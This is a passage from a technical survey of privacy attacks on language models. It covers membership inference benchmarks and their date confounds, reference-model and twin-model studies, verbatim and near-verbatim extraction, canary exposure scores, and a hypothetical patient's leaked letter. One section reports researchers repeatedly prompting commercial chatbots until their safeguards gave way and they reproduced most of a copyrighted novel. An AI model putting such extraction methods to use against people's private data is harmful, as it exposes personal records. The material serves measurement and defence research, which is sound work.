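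The trouble is that these members and non-members differ in date and topic as well as membership. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight published datasets with "blind" classifiers, which sort the texts without consulting any model. The blind classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight. Four of the comparisons show how little the classifiers needed:

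| Dataset | False-positive rate | Members caught by best attack | Members caught by blind classifier | What the classifier relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% | Word counts, including years |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% | Changes in the site's standard preface |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years of the cited papers |
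| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% | A few individual words |

On WikiMIA, a rule based only on the latest date in each text identified 52.3% of members, more than any attack on a model. The member and non-member Gutenberg books came from the same decades, but the non-members were added to the website later, when its links ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". Even a one-month gap changed the wording of papers. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from the month before to mention terms such as "GPT-4".

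Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, came to the same conclusion about six datasets, including two that some of them had built. Their classifier, which only counted words, reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA. After they cut the first and last tenth of each Gutenberg book to remove the standard text, the classifier still reached 0.89, partly by recognizing old spellings such as "mediæval". They counted at least ten new attacks that relied on datasets of this kind. Other researchers had used such datasets to judge whether watermarking protects privacy and whether a model has "unlearned" a text.

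The attacks may still have detected some real memorization along with the difference in dates, but the benchmarks can't separate the two. Researchers continued to use such benchmarks after the criticism. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only a model's text replies. The attacker gives the model the start of a document, samples many continuations and measures how much they overlap with the real ending. The attack reached an AUC of up to 0.64 against versions of GPT-3.5 on WikiMIA. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge the date problem and explain that few other benchmarks exist for closed models. The date problem makes it hard to interpret their finding that GPT-4o resists the attack better than older models.

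Duan and colleagues ran a fairer test on the Pythia models. The developers of these models trained them on a public collection called the Pile and held out a random part of it, which provides non-members from the same population as the training data. Five attacks, including the loss, zlib, Min-K% and reference scores, stayed below an AUC of 0.6 on every type of text except computer code. The reference score reached 0.579 on Wikipedia against the 12-billion-parameter model. When Duan and colleagues replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onward, the same attack on the same model reached 0.796.

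Duan and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to the single pass over the data and partly to overlap between texts. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia texts also occurred somewhere in the training data, and for code the figure was 76.9%. Held-out texts with this much overlap are only loosely non-members. When they kept only non-members with little overlap, Min-K%'s AUC on biomedical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. But this filter made members and non-members different again. Meeus and colleagues' word counter, which uses no language model, reached an AUC of 0.783 on biomedical papers filtered in the same way.

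Testing for exact membership can also be too narrow to measure privacy risk. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each of a set of members with a random one. At a reference-score threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of true non-members, fewer than 1% of these altered members were flagged. The low rate is unsurprising, because an out-of-place token makes any text harder to predict. But a copy of Dana's letter with one typing error could contain her full medical history and still be classified as a text the model had never seen.

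### Stronger attacks on pretrained models

Results may be near chance because the low-compute scores miss evidence of membership, or because pretraining leaves little evidence to find. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated this by running the full LiRA attack. They trained more than 4,000 models with a GPT-2 design, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of C4, a web collection. Each main attack used 128 extra models. Doubling that number to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so more models would probably not have helped much.

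Hayes and colleagues trained models for one pass over the data with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. LiRA clearly beat guessing against these models but never reached an AUC of 0.7. It scored 0.592 against the 10-million-parameter model, 0.699 at 85 million, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 at 1 billion. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack when the dataset grew with the model, but they did leak more when the researchers held the dataset at about 8.3 million texts.

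Repeated passes over the training data raised the AUC above 0.7. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its dataset, and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. Ten passes raised the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. A clinic that trains a model on each letter several times is closer to this case than to ordinary pretraining.

Results for individual texts were also unstable. The chance of correctly identifying a given training text was often close to 50% and varied with the random order of the training data, with an average standard deviation of 14 percentage points. An attacker could therefore reach different conclusions about the same document depending on which training run they targeted.

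Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training set. Of these, 713 were in it, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. But the model was extremely unlikely to output any of them. Even the easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference can therefore succeed on a text that an attacker is very unlikely to extract.

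### A twin for OLMo 2

Hayes and colleagues could use LiRA only because they built all the models themselves, and those models were trained on far less text per parameter than current models are. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) used a different design to study a released model, OLMo 2 1B. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit, trained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a mid-training stage, and published the data and their order.

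Banaei and colleagues started from the model checkpoint Ai2 saved just before mid-training. They repeated mid-training with the same data in the same order, but put their own documents in 0.2% of the positions. The model from Ai2's original run serves as the reference. Its training data were identical everywhere else, which makes it a better reference than any real attacker would have.

The documents formed 7,814 pairs. Nearly all were real text, drawn from scientific papers on arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in each pair came from the same source and were similar in length and in difficulty for the model before the stage began. A coin flip decided which one went into training. The main results concern 4,832 pairs whose chosen document appeared once, and for which a search of Ai2's training data had found no matching passage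 of 40 words or more.

For each document $d$, Banaei and colleagues measured the gain in average log-probability per token over the twin, which is the reference ratio:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{new}}(d) - L_{\text{twin}}(d)$$

The documents that went into training, each appearing once among tens of billions of tokens, gained 0.0221 nats per token more than their partners (a nat is 1.44 bits). This difference makes a typical token about 2% more probable. The trained document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, which would almost never happen by chance.

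The trace is rarely strong enough to identify one document. The reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767, but identified only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.19% at a rate of 0.1%. The difference between partners had a standard deviation of 0.0309 nats across pairs, which was larger than the average effect. Training shifted the whole group slightly instead of making some members stand out.

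Without a reference model, the attacks did barely better than chance. The loss score had an AUC of 0.519, the zlib ratio 0.517 and Min-K% 0.527. The two groups were equally difficult, so these scores could barely distinguish them. With a reference model that an attacker might plausibly obtain, another Ai2 run on the same data in a different order, the AUC rose to 0.745. With the copy saved before mid-training, which anyone can download, it was only 0.603.

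Banaei and colleagues had only one twin, so they could not run the full LiRA attack, which needs many models. Instead, they divided each document's reference ratio by an estimate of its noise, based on how much the difference varied from token to token. This "standardized ratio" raised the share of members caught at 1% false positives from 3.8% to 8.8%.

Setting a separate threshold for each document source helped more. The arXiv non-members had the highest scores, so a single threshold had to be high enough to exclude them, and few members from other sources could pass it. Separate thresholds raised the share of members caught to 16.5% with the plain ratio and 31.4% with the standardized one. With the plain ratio, the attack caught 52.0% of the short, often formulaic StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The attacker would need to know each document's source and have comparable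 non-members from it. Each threshold here also depends on a small number of high-scoring non-members.

### What a flag is worth when members are rare

Someone who screens documents for membership will usually find few members among them. Suppose the pool contains a million documents, of which 0.2%, or 2,000, were in the training data. An attack with a true-positive rate of 3.8% flags 76 of these. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,980 of the 998,000 non-members:

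$$\text{precision} = \frac{76}{76 + 9{,}980} \approx 0.8\%$$

At a prevalence of 0.2%, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged documents would be a member. Precision would be 17% at a prevalence of 5%, and 79% with equal numbers of members and non-members. Even the higher detection rate of 31.4%, from the standardized ratio with separate thresholds, would give a precision of only about 6% at a prevalence of 0.2%.

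Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual members while limiting the expected share of wrong identifications to 5%. Using one threshold procedure for all sources, they identified no documents with the plain ratio at any share of members in the pool up to 50%. With the standardized ratio, they identified about 54 of the 4,832 members when half the pool were members, and essentially none when members made up 5% or less.

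### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

A higher dose made individual documents much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times and compared them with papers that stayed out:

| Copies in mid-training | Average effect, nats per token | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

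The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.726 nats at 32. The detection rates for repeated documents are rough because each number of copies was tested on only about 100 pairs, or 40 at 32 copies, so one or two high-scoring non-members determined the threshold. Even at eight copies, if 0.2% of the candidates were members, only 13% of those flagged would be members.

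The model forgot more of what it learned from documents early in mid-training than from later ones, but tests of the finished model didn't reveal this because both were about equally detectable by then. Banaei and colleagues therefore examined 24 copies of the model saved during mid-training. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 updates had an average peak effect of 0.0843 nats, of which 21% remained at the end. Those inserted after update 20,000 peaked at only 0.0217 nats but kept 82%. Both groups ended at about 0.018 nats.

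Early and late documents were similarly exposed because of Ai2's training schedule. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell steadily to zero, so the model learned more from early documents but had more time to forget them. A different schedule could leave early and late documents unequally exposed. The saved copies of the model also missed the true peaks by an average of 495 updates, so these figures probably understate how much the model forgot.

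Post-training removed little of the average trace. Banaei and colleagues put both the new model and its twin through Ai2's full recipe of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. At the point matching Ai2's released chat model, 89% of the effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, but the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate rose slightly, to 4.7%. However, post-training often changed which documents had the clearest traces. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32. StackExchange posts became much less exposed, and their AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745.

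### Shifts in unseen documents and unstable synthetic ones

The new model also assigned higher probabilities than the twin to documents it had not been trained on. Unseen arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, almost twice the 0.0232 gained from training on a particular arXiv paper. Unseen Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, so the model had probably become better at predicting scientific papers in general. Differences in hardware and software between the two runs could also explain some of the shift.

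Without similar unseen papers as a baseline, an attacker who compared a paper's score under the two models could easily mistake this general improvement for evidence of membership. The study's matched partners guard against this error because their scores received the same kind of boost. Matched papers must share a format as well as a subject. In one group, Banaei and colleagues inserted papers in LaTeX and held out papers whose text came from PDFs. Scores from the twin, which had trained on neither set, separated the two with an AUC of 0.84. The researchers excluded the group from their main results.

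They also excluded 200 pairs of synthetic texts (model-written passages, shuffled text and random tokens). Training had an average effect of 0.0564 nats on these, more than twice its effect on the real documents, but this did not make them easier to identify, and the AUC was only 0.645. Scores for the random and model-written texts varied a lot between independent training runs, and a few extreme values among the non-members would have largely determined any threshold set for a low false-positive rate. Many canaries also contain random strings, so a leakage rate for canaries needs a baseline of similar canaries and may not match the rate for ordinary prose.

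### One document or a whole collection

The same weak evidence becomes strong when many documents share it. Averaging the differences over many pairs reduces the random variation but leaves the small effect of training intact. In the OLMo 2 study, the average difference between partners was 0.71 times its standard deviation. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting real training, the number of pairs needed is approximately

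$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{0.71}\right)^2 \approx 12.3$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard statistical values for those two chances. Thirteen matched pairs are therefore enough, and Banaei and colleagues confirmed this by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from their data. With the other Ai2 run as the reference, the number was 14. With the public copy from before mid-training, it was 87. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, had already argued that membership inference works on large language models only when the tester pools multiple documents.

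Pooling results across documents does not correct a bad comparison. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts. Neither set had been used in mid-training, but the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. The difference between the two sources does not average out, so adding more documents makes the wrong answer look more certain. Testers who choose at random which documents or canaries to plant can use the ones they left out as comparable non-members and measure their false-positive rate. An outsider has to find comparable non-members, and the ones in WikiMIA were not comparable.

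A publisher with thousands of articles may be able to meet these conditions and show that a developer used its archive. A patient group might too, if it holds dozens of the clinic's letters and similar letters that were certainly kept out of training. For a person who has written 30 forum posts, a test could succeed on the posts together even if it fails on each one, but it would need posts with a similar style and subject that the model wasn't trained on. Dana's employer has only one letter, and even proof that the clinic used most of its archive for training wouldn't show whether that letter was included.

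## When reproduced text counts as extracted training data

Dana's employer already had her letter and only wanted to know whether the clinic had trained on it. An extraction attacker wants the text itself. It is hard to measure how often extraction works by comparing outputs with training data, because a model may reproduce a memorized passage in only one reply out of a thousand, or with a comma changed. It may also output, word for word, a text that was never in its training data.

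### The 50-token test

The usual test takes 100 tokens from a training document. The tester prompts the model with the first 50, generates a continuation with greedy decoding, and counts the passage as extracted if the next 50 tokens match the document exactly. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the shortest output that researchers tend to accept as evidence.

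The test suits a developer, who has the training data. It overstates the risk from a stranger who wants Dana's phone number but doesn't have the 50 tokens that come before it. A persistent attacker who does have those tokens can try many times, so the test understates that risk because greedy decoding gives only one try.

### Passages that come out only sometimes

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with the probability $q$ that the model generates the exact continuation in one sample. The chance that the passage appears at least once in $n$ samples is again $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the chance is about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 samples, or roughly $3/q$ for any small $q$. In a collection of 10,000 passages, each with $q = 0.001$, the 50-token test could count none as extracted, while sampling once for each passage would reproduce about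 ten of them.

A tester who can see token probabilities can compute $q$ directly, but one with only chat access has to estimate it by sampling, which is impractical when $q$ is very small.

The decoding method also affects $q$. Much of this research samples only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so $q$ is exactly zero if any token in the true text falls outside the top 40 at its step.

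### Copies with small changes

In the *Great Gatsby* example, the exact text had a probability of 14.3%, the version that ended with an ellipsis had 14.8%, and a third version, two characters away from the book, had 6.7%, for a total of 36%. Ignoring punctuation therefore raises the passage's rate from one sample in seven to about one in three.

Near-verbatim extraction counts every version of a passage within a set edit distance of the original. The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) allows up to five token edits. In two of its examples, the exact text had a probability of zero, but the near-verbatim versions had combined probabilities of 0.863 and 0.822. An exact-match test would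 classify both passages as safe, although more than four out of five samples would contain them almost word for word.

There are too many possible variants to calculate the probability of each one, so the researchers use beam search, which keeps a limited set of promising partial continuations at each step. They then add the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. The total is a lower bound because the search misses some variants.

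How closely the output must match the training text depends on the secret. Exact matching is the right test for Dana's phone number, since changing one digit turns it into someone else's. It is too strict for the letter, which would still reveal her medical history if a comma changed.

### Comparing training text with text the model never saw

Neither a match nor a high $q$ shows memorization by itself, because a good model also predicts text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the same procedure on comparable non-members and calls this a matched comparison.

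They demonstrated the method on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. Their candidates were 5,000 Wikipedia passages that the model had trained on, from entries dated January 2021 to December 2023. As controls they drew 5,000 passages of the same length from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. Before looking at any scores, they fixed the prompts (the 50 tokens before each passage), the decoding method and the false-positive rate they would accept. They then computed $q$ for every control and ranked each candidate against them. With $N$ controls, the conformal p-value of a candidate $s$ is

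$$p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

If the candidate were a non-member like the controls, it would be equally likely to land at any of the 5,001 ranks, so a p-value of 0.1% or less would occur at most 0.1% of the time. To get a p-value that low, the candidate must beat the threshold, which is the fifth-highest control score. At most four controls can then match or beat it, so its p-value is at most 5/5,001, just under 0.1%.

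The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. A clinic with 99 held-out letters could never obtain a p-value below 1%.

Cooper and colleagues tried continuations of 10 and 50 tokens:

| | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate estimated from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a passage must exceed to pass at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
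| Training passages that pass, minus the expected 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

At 10 tokens, the apparent extraction rate is 7.54% and the false-positive rate is 1.84%. The procedure would therefore produce about 24% of the apparent extractions without any memorization, though the comparison can't identify which ones. A tester who looked only at training text would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization.

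The longer continuations produced far fewer matches but better evidence. A 50-token continuation from a non-member passage almost never has a high probability, so even one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 stands out.

The controls are newer than the candidates, a weakness they share with the date-based membership benchmarks. Duan and colleagues saw an attack improve sharply when they switched to newer Wikipedia articles as non-members. If the 2024 entries are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to training, the control scores are too low and the true share of false positives is above 24%. Contamination has the opposite effect, making control scores too high. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. At the strictest setting for 50-token passages, where the single highest control sets the threshold, removing these twelve raised the estimated memorization rate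 from 0.44% to 3.06%.

The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests 5,000 non-members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% should expect about five to pass by chance. Keeping the chance of any false claim to 0.1% across all 5,000 would require about five million controls.

A passage that fails the test may still be memorized, because a different prompt or decoding method might make the model reproduce it. The test limits false alarms but doesn't measure how many memorized passages it misses. All 5,000 candidates were in OLMo's training data, and the great majority failed. If Dana's letter failed such a test, the clinic could say only that this procedure had found no evidence of memorization.

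### When the prompt supplies the text

A capable chatbot will usually repeat a sentence when a user asks it to. If the sentence happens to be in its training data, has the user extracted it?

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and the other researchers who attacked GPT-2 called a text extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely output. Under this definition, a sentence can count as extractable even if the model is only repeating it from the prompt. The researchers noticed this problem and used only short prompts to avoid it. They also noted that no simple change to the definition would fix it, since a user could instead ask the model to put the sentence in lowercase.

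Cooper and colleagues tried the request on the chat version of OLMo 2 32B. The model repeated 70.1% of 3,000 training passages exactly, and 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never seen. The matched comparison needs no special rule for this case. Because the unseen controls score as high as the training passages, they raise the threshold, and the test yields no evidence of memorization.

Other prompts give away the answer less obviously. Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a text counts as memorized if a computer search can find a prompt that is shorter than the text and still produces it. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B, with a slightly looser condition for success. They found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which many websites quote. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player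 Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training data ended. The second prompt reused several words from the remark. Finding such a prompt therefore doesn't prove memorization, though one counterexample doesn't show how often the method fails.

### Is word-for-word output evidence of memorization?

Morris and colleagues argue that a model's output of a text doesn't necessarily prove memorization. A determined user can get a model to produce almost any string, and a model can solve an addition problem it has never seen. Even when the prompt contains only the words that preceded the text in training, they argue, the model might produce the text by generalizing well.

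The best-known evidence on this side comes from Liu and colleagues, whose retrained model still completed about 40% of the passages they had deleted from its data. In a second experiment, they took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 garbled copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, so the copies shared almost no runs of words with the original. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters then completed the original word for word.

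Cooper and colleagues reply that neither team removed near-copies of training data from the texts it treated as unseen. Training a model on a passage with different punctuation is in effect training it on the passage. If a model completes a famous line of the US Constitution after someone deletes the exact copies from its training data, it has most likely memorized the line from the near-copies that remain.

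Liu and colleagues' results support this reply. They searched the training data for near-copies of some of the passages that the retrained model still completed, and found at least one for each. Their stated conclusion is also narrower than the one Cooper and colleagues attribute to them. They object to defining a member by exact overlap with the training data, a definition that Cooper and colleagues also reject.

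The matched comparison handles the addition problem better than near-copies, which do not solve it. A model that can add will also solve sums that were not in its training data, so the controls will score as high as the training examples, and none of those examples will pass the test.

Morris and colleagues' own measure also relies on a baseline, which they get from a reference model. They compare one text under two models, while Cooper and colleagues compare two sets of texts under one model. Often only the second approach is practical for an outsider, who can't retrain the clinic's model but may be able to find similar letters. Both groups agree that a match without a baseline is weak evidence, so they disagree less than it first appears.

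### Memorized but out of reach

Cooper and colleagues also tested whole books on Llama 3.1 70B. They took four books from Books3, a collection in Llama's training data, and paired each with a book that the same author published after the training cutoff. They removed passages in which the newer book quotes older text, such as the repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*. They then set the threshold at the score of the newer book's highest-scoring 50-token passage, rounded up to a power of ten.

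| Book | Threshold | Share of the book above it | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | $10^{-24}$ | Almost none | Not reported |

A probability as small as $10^{-27}$ can be evidence of memorization because it is the product of 50 token probabilities. If every token had a probability of 29%, the passage would have a probability of about $10^{-27}$. The model never assigned a probability that high to any 50 consecutive tokens in the new text of *Sunrise on the Reaping*.

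These thresholds are less reliable than the one for Wikipedia. Each is based on the highest score in a single control book, so it has no estimated false-positive rate, and a different control book could have led to a higher threshold. The last column suggests that this matters little for the three memorized books, since most of the text that passed would still pass if the threshold were 100,000 times higher.

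Sampling would produce hardly any of this text at such low probabilities. A 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ requires about $3 \times 10^{21}$ samples. At a thousand queries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. A passage with a probability of $10^{-27}$ would take a million times longer.

Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes a matched comparison and that an attacker is nearly certain to obtain within a realistic number of queries. The model has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but with an illustrative limit of 100,000 queries, 12.3% of the book is extractable word for word and 18.7% near-verbatim.

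An attacker can also extract text with beam search instead of sampling. One such search used about as much compute as 20 samples per passage and recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, including 1.8% of the book that 100,000 samples would not reliably have produced. The search requires token probabilities, so it is a risk mainly for models whose weights are public.

The probability of a whole passage can also be a poor guide to privacy risk when the secret is only a small part of it. Suppose a passage in Dana's letter has a probability of $10^{-20}$ because the doctor writes in an odd style, but the model gives her last four digits a probability of 0.66 once it has the exact words before them. Someone sampling from the model almost certainly wouldn't get that passage, but someone with a redacted copy of the letter could prompt the model with the odd wording and would probably get the digits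 on the first or second try.

Courts have started to ask whether a model that can output a text also contains a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper describe two decisions that reached different conclusions. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy. Both are copyright cases, and neither settles how data protection law should treat text that a model has memorized but nobody can realistically extract.

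### From GPT-2 to whole books

In the 2021 attack on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues looked for outputs to which the model gave a high probability, but many of these were not memorized. Some counted from 1 to 100, and others repeated "I love you". The team therefore compared each output's probability with the one a smaller model gave it, or with how well zlib compressed the text, and kept those that were unexpectedly likely. They ended up with the 604 confirmed extractions that Stout cites. Newer models also continue repetitive text readily. In an informal check, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave a high probability to endless repetitions of "green pizza telescope", a phrase they made up from unrelated words.

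In 2023 Milad Nasr and other researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT. It was the first large-scale extraction from a production model, meaning one that a company offers as a service. They allowed any prompt that an attacker could write without access to the training data. This rule is closer to a real attack than the 50-token test, but it also allows the "repeat after me" request.

Much of the recent work is about books, because of the copyright lawsuits. *Extracting memorized pieces of copyrighted books from open weight language models* covers 17 open-weight models and reports recovering substantial parts of at least some books. Given only a short opening passage, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced some whole books almost word for word.

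In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial services in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and kept asking it to continue until it stopped. They counted only long stretches of near-verbatim text. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 76.8% of the book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, both of which complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after 258 attempts to get it started. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and stopped at the end of the first chapter, after producing 4.0% of the book.

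These figures aren't a fair way to rank the companies, because the researchers chose different settings for each model and didn't try to extract as much as possible from any of them. All four models are also old now. But the results do show that a commercial service's safeguards can fail to stop large-scale extraction. They hold without an elaborate baseline, because no model could reproduce nearly all of a novel from the general predictability of language alone.

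A later paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The researchers drew 100 samples for each excerpt and counted any run of five or more matching words. Cooper and colleagues object that five words is far below the usual minimum of about 37, and that the prompts were detailed plot summaries, which could have supplied some of the matching words. Liu and colleagues removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but they ran no controls on books outside the training data. The 85–90% figure therefore can't serve as a measure of memorization. The longest matches, some of more than 460 words, are much stronger evidence.

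### Why famous books show the upper end

Training data can contain a famous novel many times, both as complete copies and as quotations in reviews, essays and fan sites. To improve their chances of extracting text, Ahmed and colleagues also mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less of the book.

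*Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, is a better guide to text without a large following. Only one of its passages passed the threshold, although it was in the same collection as *The Da Vinci Code*. The Wikipedia results are also low, at 0.74% by the standard test and 2.64% by the matched comparison. Many other websites copy Wikipedia, so the rate is probably even lower for a page that exists in only one place.

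Much of the text that models reproduce word for word is boilerplate rather than literature. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment on OLMo-2-1B, and many of the passages the model completed were software licenses and other standard text that appears all over the web.

A private record usually has few copies, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) has a separate category for texts that appeared at most five times in the training data but that the Pythia models still memorized. Private text can also be repeated many times, like a mobile number in an email signature. The results for *The Hunger Games* may be a better guide to such a case than those for *Killer Instinct*.

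## Canaries and the exposure score

Someone who extracts passages of a novel from a model usually doesn't know how many copies the model trained on, or which passages it could have predicted without training on them. A canary removes both unknowns, because the tester chooses how many copies to put in the training data and generates the secret at random. Carlini and colleagues introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer*, and testers still follow it closely.

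### Planting and ranking a secret

The tester starts with a format, a fixed text with gaps. One format in *The Secret Sharer* is "The random number is" followed by nine gaps for digits. Carlini and colleagues call the set of possible fillings the randomness space, which here contains a billion numbers. The tester draws one number at random, adds the completed sentence to the training data a chosen number of times, and trains the model in the usual way.

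The tester then computes the log-perplexity of every sentence that the format allows and sorts the sentences from most to least probable. The planted sentence's position in this list is its rank. All the candidates share the same fixed wording, so the predictability of that wording can't affect the ranking.

In the paper's example, the randomly drawn number was 281265017. After training, the planted sentence took 14.63 bits, the fewest of the one billion candidates. The next candidate, 281265117, differs by one digit and took 18.56 bits, so the model gave the planted number about 15 times the probability. The next few candidates were also small variations on the planted number.

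### From rank to exposure

Ranking 100th is remarkable among a billion candidates but not among 200. The exposure score accounts for the number of candidates by measuring how much the model reduces the guessing an attacker has to do.

Suppose Dana's clinic plants a letter about an invented patient with a random four-digit code. Without the model, an attacker needs about 5,000 guesses on average, half the number of candidates $N$. With the model, the attacker can try the codes in order of probability and needs as many guesses as the true code's rank $r$. The model therefore cuts the work by a factor of $(N/2)/r$, whose base-2 logarithm is $\log_2 N - \log_2 r - 1$. Carlini and colleagues drop the constant 1 for simplicity:

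$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed to find the canary. The highest possible score for a four-digit code is $\log_2 10{,}000$, or 13.29. A code that ranks fourth scores two bits lower, at 11.29.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure | Chance of this rank or better if the model never trained on the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | 1 in 10,000 |
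| 4 | 11.29 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1 in 100 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 1 in 2 |
| 10,000 | 0 | Certain |

If the model never trained on the code, every rank is equally likely. Half of the ranks are 5,000 or better, so the median exposure is about 1. The mean is higher because a few lucky codes get large scores:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{N}{r} \;\approx\; \int_0^1 -\log_2 u \, du \;=\; \log_2 e \;\approx\; 1.44$$

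A tester should therefore expect an average exposure of 1.4 from a model that has memorized nothing. A single canary with an exposure of 3 is also weak evidence of memorization, since one untrained code in eight scores 3 or higher. Averages are more reliable. The scores of untrained codes have a standard deviation of about 1.44, so the average of 64 such codes would seldom exceed 1.8.

Exposure scores from different formats are not comparable. A score of 13 is close to the maximum for a four-digit code, but for a nine-digit social security number it corresponds to a rank of about 122,000. An attacker trying candidates in the model's order would need far fewer guesses than the 500 million expected without the model, but would still have to test many wrong numbers first.

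When there are too many candidates to rank, testers use one of two shortcuts. The first is to rank the secret against a random sample. The image experiments in *Unmasking the Secret Code* compared each true code with 19,999 of its nearly nine trillion possible alternatives. This capped the exposure score at 14.29, and a code that ranked first in the sample could still have had hundreds of millions of better-scoring alternatives outside it. The second shortcut is to fit a skewed bell curve to the scores of a sample and use its tail to estimate how many candidates would score better than the true secret. The resulting exposure score can exceed the true maximum, which helps to distinguish a secret that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead. This is also why some exposure scores in *The Secret Sharer* are above 30 when the maximum for nine digits is 29.9.

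### Why the top-ranked code may never appear

A code can rank first even if the model never produces it, because exposure compares codes only with other codes. The model may assign a higher probability to a different kind of continuation, such as a word.

Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely code by choosing the wrong first digit. Suppose the code is 73, and a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to 0 as the first digit and 0.2 to 7. After 0, all ten digits are equally likely, so each code that starts with 0 has a probability of 0.03. After 7, the digit 3 has a probability of 0.9, so 73 has a probability of 0.18. If every other code is less likely, 73 ranks first out of 100, but greedy decoding starts with 0, the most likely first digit, and never produces 73. Sampling would produce it about once in six attempts.

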